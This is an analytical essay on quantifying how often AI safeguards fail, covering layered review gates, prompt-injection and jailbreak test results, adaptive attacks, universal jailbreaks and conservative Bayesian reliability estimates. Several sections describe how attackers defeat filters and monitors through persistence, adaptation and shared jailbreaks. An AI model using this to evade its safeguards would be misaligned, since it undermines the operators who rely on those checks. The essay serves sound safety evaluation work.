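The dependence is clearer in the commands that people refused. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If human review and auto mode were independent, people would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have stopped six more commands, little more than a third of the number predicted by multiplying the failure probabilities.

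The 5.2% estimate is based on only six cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%, and it would be wider if many testers saw the same command. The experiment also did not include people who knew that a model was checking the same commands, and such people might read the prompts even less carefully.

Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest measuring dependence as the share of demands on which both safeguards actually fail, divided by the product of their pfds. This ratio is 1 if the safeguards fail independently, and it cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger pfd. For the person and auto mode, the maximum is 1.16 and the observed value is 1.10. For two filters that each miss 1% of demands, the maximum is 100. Multiplication can therefore mislead most for good safeguards, whose developers have the most reason to use it.

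### Adding a block or releasing one

Everything so far assumes that either safeguard can stop a dangerous case by itself. A case then gets through only if both safeguards miss it, so adding a second safeguard can't raise the pfd as long as the first works as before. It does increase false blocks, because each safeguard adds its own.

Auto mode's two stages have the opposite layout, because the reasoning stage can only release what the fast filter flagged. In this release-a-block layout, a demand gets through if either stage misses it:

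pfd = first stage's miss rate + share of demands that the first stage catches and the second releases

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, adding the second stage raised misses on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17% and cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. The figures in Anthropic's article imply that the second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions the fast filter had caught, along with 95% of the harmless calls it had wrongly flagged. Multiplying 6.6% by 11% would give a pfd of 0.7%, about one twenty-third of the measured 17%.

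Anthropic's filter against weapons requests has a similar limit. The second classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the whole filter misses at least as many requests as the probe does.

How the layers are arranged can matter much more than how good each one is. The planted commands show what would happen if the same person and model made the same judgements under different rules.

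| Rule | Commands missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode decides alone | 116 (11.0%) |
| Either the person or auto mode can block | 110 (10.4%) |
| A block stands only if both agree | 916 (87.0%) |

The last rule resembles a system that lets users override every block. Real users would probably check a command more carefully if a model had already blocked it, so 87% is likely too high. But the operator of such a system should still count any dangerous action that a user releases as a miss.

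### Layers around an AI agent

Multiplication always works if the second figure is the right one:

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

In Anthropic's test of hidden instructions, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without a gate. The Auto-review gate missed about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so 5.83% succeeded with it in place. Multiplying 19.03% by a miss rate measured on a different set of attacks, including many that the model would have ignored anyway, could give the wrong result.

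Auto mode's clean result in the same test is little evidence about whether its layers fail together, because almost no attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode.

Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers "compound". A probe scans what the agent reads, and a classifier checks the agent's actions. An attack has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and still produce an action that the classifier allows. The text that misled the agent cannot mislead the classifier directly, because the classifier is never given that text.

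This design removes one important common cause of failure, but others remain. The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they might both treat the same risky command as routine. An attack could also lead to an action that closely resembles what the user asked for. Anthropic's article does not report how often attacks that escape the probe also escape the classifier, so it supports the claim that two layers are better than one, but not a specific value for the product of their failure probabilities.

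### What can be claimed without independence

If either of two safeguards can block on its own, their combined pfd is no higher than the lower of their individual pfds. This bound holds whether or not their failures are dependent, but both pfds must apply to the same mix of demands. For the person and auto mode, the bound is 11.0%, close to the observed 10.4%. For two filters with pfds of 1% and 5%, the bound is 1%, whereas multiplying the pfds gives 0.05%.

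Littlewood and Povyakalo offer a bound between these extremes. They ask the assessor for one number, the doubt d, which is the probability that the safeguards fail together more often than independence predicts. If the assessor is right to worry, the worst case is that the second safeguard adds nothing. With A as the better safeguard,

combined pfd ≤ (1 − d) × pfd of A × pfd of B + d × pfd of A

| Doubt about independence | Bound for filters with pfds of 1% and 5% |
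|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.145% |
| 50% | 0.525% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even 10% doubt that the safeguards fail independently almost triples the product. The effect is greater for better safeguards. If two safeguards each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1%, the product is one in a million, but 10% doubt raises the upper bound on the probability that both fail to about one in 10,000.

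Littlewood and Povyakalo's work began with a real protection system that had to fail on no more than one demand in a million. Its engineers claimed probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 0.01% and 1% for the two channels (the separate systems that could each shut the plant down) and multiplied them. They believed both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism about each channel is very different from optimism about how the two fail together, and that nobody had shown the pessimism outweighed the optimism. If there is a 10% chance that the multiplied figure is too low, their upper bound on the system's pfd is about 11 in a million.

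Tests of the whole system can reduce the doubt. If the channels' probabilities of failure on demand are 0.01% and 0.1%, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a system failure to support a claim that the system's probability is one in a million, while an assessor with 1% doubt needs 1,055. These totals use the least favourable prior that fits the stated doubt.

So the answer depends heavily on d, and we have little evidence for choosing its value. Littlewood and Povyakalo cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote versions of the same program. For 23 of 162 pairs, or 14%, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two versions failed together no more often than independent versions would. The true share could be higher, because the test can miss dependence when joint failures are rare. For two AI filters with similar training,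 a doubt d well above 50% seems reasonable, which brings the bound close to the pfd of the better filter.

### A safeguard that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified without assuming that failures are independent. They started with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failure on demand had to be no higher than 0.1%. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

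In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), they call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it would never fail however long it ran. Their bound is

combined pfd ≤ pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

The proof pessimistically assumes that if B has any fault, it fails whenever A does. The system can then fail on a demand only if A fails on that demand and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a hard demand that makes A fail doesn't make a fault in B more likely. If A has a 0.1% chance of failing on a demand and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect, the system's chance of failing on a demand is at most one in a million.

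The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked. If engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, both channels could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that defeat both:

combined pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd of A × probability that B is imperfect

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a British limit on claims about common-cause faults in nuclear systems. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses that figure to calculate a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the same two channels. C accounts for over 90% of this total, so improving either channel would barely reduce it.

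A learned classifier can hardly serve as B, the safeguard that might be perfect. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) bases the case for perfection on a design so simple that its developers had a chance of getting it right. A language model has billions of parameters and no complete specification of what counts as dangerous. A single failure also disproves perfection, and auto mode has already missed many dangerous actions, so its probability of being imperfect is 100% and the formula reduces to the other safeguard's pfd.

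A simple restriction outside the model is a better candidate. Suppose a review gate misses 17% of attempts to delete a database, and the agent's account has read-only access to that database. If there is a 2% chance that somebody set up the permission wrongly or left a way around it, the bound is 0.34%, plus C. The bound covers only deletion of that database, and the agent might still copy the data somewhere else.

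The pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does can become optimistic once results come in. Under this assumption, a single demand on which A fails and B works proves that B is perfect. Popov shows that the calculation gives this result, which no sensible assessor would accept after one success.

### Measuring how often both miss

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by testing both safeguards on the same planted threats and recording both verdicts. Popov recommends recording all four combinations of success and failure, because a record of system failures alone does not show how the channels depend on each other.

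Records of normal operation often lack this information. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that once one channel has shut a plant down, people may never find out whether the other would have done so. Likewise, auto mode's reasoning stage never examines actions that the fast filter allowed. A developer could run it on those actions in the background and record its verdicts.

If the developer planted 2,000 threats to test the filters with pfds of 1% and 5%, the weaker filter would miss about 100. The developer can check how many of those the stronger filter also misses. If the filters fail independently, the number will be about one. If the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, the number will be about 20, and the combined pfd will be 1%, no better than the stronger filter alone.

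If the developer then trains both filters on the threats that got past them, it has to repeat the test with new threats. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. After the training, both filters could have lower pfds but share a larger proportion of their remaining misses.

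## What does a past record say once attackers adapt?

Pressure in a chemical plant rises for reasons unrelated to the relief valve's weak points, so last year's demands on the valve are a reasonable guide to next year's. But someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can search for a filter's weak points. If the filter blocks a request, they can reword it and try again, and they will probably keep using whatever finally works. The filter's record therefore shows how well it did against the people who attacked it at the time, with the methods they knew then.

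### One attempt or a hundred

The pfd for a single attempt can be much lower than the chance that a persistent attacker gets through at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a pfd of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could truthfully report that the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, even though most attackers who try 100 times succeed.

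Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed. Bans reduce the chance that an attacker ever succeeds, because they cut the series of attempts short. The next table gives hypothetical figures for both effects. An attacker who learns has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on. Where there are bans, each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of ending the attack for good.

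| | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, no bans | 10% | 63% |
| Learning, no bans | 43% | Almost 100% |
| No learning, bans | 8% | 17% |
| Learning and bans | 33% | 59% |

With learning and no bans, more than half of attackers succeed within 12 attempts. Without learning, it takes 69.

If an attacker doesn't learn, their chance of succeeding before being banned is p / (p + (1 − p)b), where b is the chance that a block leads to a ban. This gives the 17% in the table, and would give under 5% if one block in five led to a ban. But a banned attacker may come back with a new account, and one who can open five accounts one after another has a 60% chance instead of 17%.

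Real attempts are rarely independent, so the success rate for one attempt is a poor basis for calculating the chance of at least one success in 100. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded at least once 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

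Some targets are probably much harder than others. If attacks worked 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets and never on the rest, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. In that case, more attempts of the same kind would not break the remaining targets, but a new kind of attack might.

Persistence still made a large difference in another of Anthropic's tests, which allowed up to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, and the safeguards may have protected only three of them. In a coding environment,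 none of 200 attempts succeeded.

### When a working method spreads

An attacker who finds a method that works may publish or sell it. People who could not have found it themselves can then get past the safeguard on their first attempt.

Suppose a filter has stopped 10,000 demands without a known miss, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its pfd. Somebody then publishes a method that gets past it nine times in ten. The next month, 200 of 1,000 demands use the method and the filter misses 180 of them, so its pfd for the month is 18%. If every attacker adopted the method, the pfd would be 90%.

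The log would gain 820 correct blocks but no record of the 180 misses. An analyst who added the new blocks to the old ones would count 10,820 demands without a known miss and lower the upper bound slightly, to 0.028%. The calculation fails because it assumes a constant pfd. The number of blocks might even fall, since attackers who succeed at once no longer need dozens of attempts.

The most damaging case is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found one for every system it had tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

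### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

Developers often test a safeguard on a fixed set of known attacks. The results can look excellent because the developer may have trained the safeguard on similar attacks, and because the attacks do not change when they fail.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that make the user's own instructions more prominent, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%. For a model trained to resist planted instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%.

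Four of the 12 defences were filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues also tried combining filters, and their attacks still got through.

More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online competition. They succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded.

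Fixed and adaptive results differ partly because they are measured in different units. With a fixed set, each attack gets one try. An adaptive attacker can revise an attack many times, so 95% is the share of cases in which some attempt eventually worked. That is closer to the probability that a given attacker succeeds than to a pfd per attempt.

The tests of filters also favoured attackers by showing the attack program the filter's confidence score after each try. A public service would normally show only whether it had blocked the request. But keeping a defence's design secret may not help much. Against a defence that depends on a hidden prompt, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

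The filters in the study were mostly small classifiers, and large commercial systems have since done better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, against four families of automated attack. The tests made hundreds of thousands of attempts using 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. The best adaptive search succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, or about 900. Fixed disguises almost never worked, so a developer who had tested only those would have concluded that almost nothing gets through.

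Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded even less often. On a later Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios (The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). By the rule of three, attackers of the same ability could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such scenarios. This bound does not apply to more skilled attackers or to methods invented later.

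A test in which every attack failed is weaker evidence when the attackers could not adapt to the model being tested, as with the 720 failed attempts against auto mode. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, and in 2.09% with safeguards on. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

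Adaptive tests can also overstate how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use. Apollo Research designed its attacks to find failures, so Anthropic warns that auto mode's 7% miss rate on them "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". A gate that has to catch both an agent's mistakes and deliberate attacks needs a separate miss rate for each.

### Measuring effort

If enough persistence will defeat any safeguard, the amount of persistence it takes may be a more useful measure than a probability of failure. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and colleagues, proposed measuring security by how much effort attackers spend before they breach a system, much as engineers measure reliability by how long a system runs before it fails. The proposal was tentative and left many questions open, including how to measure effort.

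The UK AI Security Institute now reports how many hours its experts need to break a system's safeguards. In two tests about six months apart, they looked for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the first system, because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. A pass-or-fail test would have given both systems the same failing result.

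Each of those times seems to come from a single search, so luck could have changed the ratio considerably. The effort required also varies by subject, and Xander Davies of the institute puts it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). A developer that advertised the five hours would be describing the best-defended part of its system.

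FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures attackers' effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its staff ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. To count, a jailbreak had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
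|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyber attacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit on cost, much as a clean record gives an upper limit on pfd. It applies to attackers who use FAR.AI's tools without much skill. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

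Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can understate the cost of finding the first one. Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. An attacker might find the first for about $100 if all 100 are different, but if they are minor variations on one method, the attacker has to find that method first, which could cost far more. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates the cost of the first success separately.

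The estimate also depends on the automated grader's accuracy. When people checked its verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had missed 21 of the 85 answers they considered harmful, about a quarter. Some working jailbreaks may therefore have fallen short of the three-quarters threshold, in which case the true cost is lower than estimated.

### From effort to risk

We can infer little about risk from a figure like seven hours or $14,000 without comparing it with what attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make that comparison in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Their example concerns novices who want a model's help to cause large-scale harm and who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

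Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing the steps an attacker would need help with. Testers then try to get useful answers from the protected model, trying the requests in any wording and order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. A curve that stays flat for weeks suggests a strong safeguard, while one that jumps after an hour and keeps climbing suggests that the tester has found a universal jailbreak.

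Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. Testers keep their accounts throughout the main test, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods, which the team cannot try.

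The developer combines the curves into a single estimate of E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. If a novice could use Q answers a day from an unprotected model, r answers would take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker is equally likely to succeed after either:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

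Here p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t causes the harm. The last ingredient is willingness to pay, the distribution f(t) of how much time people will invest before they give up. Then

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this with the protected model available, and again with no model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

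A simplified example shows why attackers' willingness to spend time matters so much. Suppose 20 people a year try to break a safeguard. Half give up after one month, 30% after four months, 15% after a year and 5% after two years. Anyone who spends enough time has a 10% chance of success.

| | Time needed | People who last that long | Successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
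| No AI model | 18 months | 5% | 0.1 | |
| Model without safeguards | 3 months | 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards that add 3 months | 6 months | 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards that add 12 months | 15 months | 5% | 0.1 | 0 |

Safeguards that add a year remove all of the extra risk, although they do not stop a determined person. But safeguards that add only seven hours would not change the second row. If an attacker could find a universal jailbreak in that time and use it for the next three months, the filter would be almost worthless against this threat.

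The calculation changes if the jailbreak soon stops working. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If the attacker had to spend seven hours finding a new jailbreak every working day for three months, evasion would take about 455 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work, which is close to the third row. This estimate assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak within a day, which is hardest for those the filter does not flag.

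### Continued testing and a month to respond

The developer in the example keeps testing after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. Testers may spend months searching, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the agreed limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they describe how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated the safeguards suddenly collapsing after someone released a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that the method does not suit harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

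The argument assumes that the test requests represent what attackers would really ask, that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use, and that the AI model behaves the same way in both settings. The risk model also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number each year is fixed, and that the AI model saves attackers only time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values.

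The most important assumption is that testers are at least as able as real attackers. If they are less able, every curve overstates the effort an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers with a record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success, give them at least as much information as attackers have, and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. They would also drop testers who do much worse than the others.

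These measures make it plausible that the average tester is better than the average novice. But novices don't have to rely on their own ability. If 10,000 people try to break a public model and one publishes a working method, a novice benefits from the best of 10,000 people's attempts, while the developer may have hired only 20 testers. Searching for published jailbreaks helps close this gap, but it cannot find methods that attackers share privately.

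The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people try to use one. That seems optimistic, since an easy and well-publicised method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts tripled, the risk could pass the limit in less than three months. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its numerical results are no more reliable than the experts' guesses about attackers' patience.

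### Can an attacker have a probability?

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They ask whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) has little meaning under this standard, because it is an average over a mix of attacks and the attacker controls the mix. If any one method works reliably, a competent attacker will use it, and the defence will fail almost every time, whatever the average was. Past data can't settle whether a defence will hold, since attackers look for the cases that the developer did not foresee.

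Cryptographers already define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computing power, and they set that limit far beyond what anyone could obtain. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence has no comparable protection if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A test can therefore show that a defence is broken, but not that it will withstand other attacks.

The opposing view is that a failure probability makes sense for a specified attacker, budget and period. Insurers estimate burglary rates even though burglars choose the easiest houses. Most people who might misuse a model have limited money, skill and patience, and Clymer and colleagues need only a cautious estimate of each. The worst-case standard also gives little help with practical decisions. The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, so all of them fail that standard. A government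 choosing which model to buy would still want to know that one costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000.

The conditional view seems better for those decisions, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the burglary comparison is imperfect, because someone who finds a jailbreak can share it with thousands of others overnight, far faster than a burglar could teach them to open a lock. Where a single success could be catastrophic, an operator should plan for a universal jailbreak and ask how quickly anyone would notice it.

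The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves room for both kinds of evidence. It recommends five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control who has access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, with outsiders either producing or reviewing some of it.
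4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step makes a probability interpretable. The principles set no limit on pfd and no minimum effort, so two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different risks.

If ten skilled testers work separately, each with 40 hours and full knowledge of a filter's design, and none succeeds, the upper bound on such a tester's chance of success is 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts, or 12,000 hours of testing. If the testers share ideas, they provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they may all overlook the same weakness.

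The result also doesn't measure how well an attacker with 400 hours would do. It won't hold indefinitely either, because a method published next week could let a beginner succeed in minutes. The claim therefore needs an expiry date, and Clymer and colleagues ask their developer to forecast only one month ahead.

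## How can logs, red-team results and expert judgement be combined conservatively?

An operator that wants to state a pfd may have a few dozen real demands labelled by experts, results from planted threats, a red-team report, and staff who know how earlier safeguards turned out. Adding all the cases together would give a case invented by a tester the same weight as a real demand. With Bayes' rule, the operator can instead use the other evidence to shape the prior, then update it with the real demands.

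### Updating a beta prior

Statisticians often express a prior for a pfd as a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The height of the curve at a pfd of x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). If the safeguard then misses k of n demands, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by x^k × (1 − x)^(n−k). The result is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a, and b + n − k in place of b. Its average is

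expected pfd = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a misses and b correct blocks.

The choice of prior matters much less after many misses than after none. An assessor with no particular opinion commonly uses either the uniform prior (a = b = 1) or the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5). After 30 misses in 300 demands, these give an expected pfd of 10.3% and 10.1% respectively. After no misses in 300, they give 0.33% and 0.17%, a twofold difference.

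Assessors who start with the same expected pfd can still reach very different estimates from the same evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use three beta priors that all have an average of 0.01%. The last column below shows what each becomes after 10,000 demands without a miss.

| Prior | Confidence that pfd is at most 0.01%, before | The same, after 10,000 clean demands |
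|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 20,000 | 60% | 80% |
| a = 1, b = 10,000 | 63% | 86% |
| a = 0.1, b = 1,000 | 83% | 98% |

Few assessors could explain why they chose one of these curves over another. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that people often pick a distribution because it makes the mathematics easy. The curve then contains unjustified assumptions, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures.

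### Stating only what can be defended

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend and leaves the rest of the prior unspecified. CBI then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, developed the idea after the licensing of Sizewell B. The software that shuts down the reactor originally had to have a pfd no higher than 0.01%, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that 0.1% would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were fairly confident of 0.01% could safely treat 0.1% as true. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when such reasoning is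 justified.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, a strict engineering goal. They want to claim only that it is at most p, a looser limit, and the safeguard has stopped n demands without a miss. Bayes' rule weights each possible pfd x by its prior probability times (1 − x)^n, the chance that it would produce a clean record. Confidence in the claim is the share of the total weight that lies at or below p. The worst prior makes that share as small as possible:

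- The assessor's belief places a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. It helps the claim least at ε itself, where a clean record is least likely.
- The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. It does most damage just above p, where it counts against the claim but is still as likely as possible to produce a clean record.

The lowest confidence the assessor can have is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

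For a claim that the pfd is at most 0.1%, with a goal of 0.01% and a target of 95% confidence, solving for n gives the number of failure-free demands required.

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met (θ) | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
| No prior (rule of three) | about 3,000 |

Under CBI, an assessor needs fewer demands than the rule of three requires if they are more than about 56% confident that the safeguard meets the goal, even though CBI assumes the worst about everything else; with less confidence, they need more. This compares only the amount of testing, because CBI's 95% is the probability that this safeguard meets the claim, and the rule of three's 95% is not.

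*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, the usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of this.

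### The goal has to be stricter than the claim

If ε equals p, the terms (1 − ε)^n and (1 − p)^n cancel, and the worst-case confidence is θ however large n is. The worst prior then puts all its weight at p or just above it, and no number of clean demands can distinguish two values that close. An assessor who is 90% confident that a gate's pfd is at most 0.1%, and can say nothing more about it, can still claim only 90% confidence in that bound after a million clean demands.

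For a claim stricter than the goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the assessor has not ruled out a pfd of exactly ε, which would make the claim false.

The closer the goal is to the claim, the more clean demands the assessor needs. With θ at 90% and a claim of 0.1%, a goal of 0.09% requires about 7,470 clean demands, while 0.05% requires about 1,490 and 0.01% requires 830. An even stricter goal reduces the number only slightly, since 90% confidence that the gate never fails would still require 747. It therefore makes sense to set the goal at about a tenth of the claim and put the effort into justifying θ.

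### What one miss does

After k misses in n challenges, the weight of each possible pfd x is its prior probability times x^k × (1 − x)^(n−k). This weight is zero at x = 0, because a perfect safeguard cannot miss. If the assessor has given only a probability θ that the pfd is at most ε, the worst prior can put all of θ at a pfd of zero. A single miss then eliminates that probability, and confidence in the claim falls to zero permanently.

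The assessor can prevent this by justifying a lower limit that the safeguard's pfd certainly can't go below. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest using the rate of catastrophic mechanical failures that no software could prevent, such as a tyre or engine failing on a motorway. For an AI safeguard, the limit could be the share of time it is off, if the operator's records show it.

The next table continues the example with θ at 90%, a goal of 0.01% and a claim of 0.1%. It gives the total number of demands needed for 95% confidence when exactly one was a miss.

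| Lower limit on the pfd | Demands needed with one miss |
|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| One in a billion | about 14,600 |
| One in a million | about 7,660 |
| One in 100,000 | about 5,400 |

Without the miss, 830 would have been enough in every row. The rule of three is much less sensitive to a miss, since one raises the requirement by a little over half. Relying on a strong prior greatly reduces the testing an assessor needs while the record is clean, but a miss then adds a great deal more.

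### Different claims have different worst cases

An operator may care more about the chance that the next demand gets through than about a limit on the pfd. Before any testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with an expert's stated confidence puts all the remaining doubt at a pfd of 100%. An expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is below one in 100,000 can therefore guarantee only that the chance of failure on the next demand is no more than about 1%. Bishop and colleagues call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the same expert's worst-case figure falls to about 0.0014%, because a safeguard that usually fails would almost certainly have failed at least once by then.

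Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an answer that is too optimistic. In the running example, with θ at 90% and 100 clean demands, the prior that is worst for the 0.1% claim gives a 0.018% chance of missing the next demand. The prior that is worst for the next demand gives 0.049%, almost three times as much.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution to a family of such questions. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and states the probability that the pfd lies in each. The worst prior places each interval's probability at a single point, and the paper's equations narrow down where those points can be. The assessor can therefore find the worst case by solving an equation instead of searching through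 every possible prior.

Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior over the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd), this requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to a pfd below one in a million and below one in 10,000. The tenfold difference comes from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, which an assessor would find hard to defend. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with CBI.

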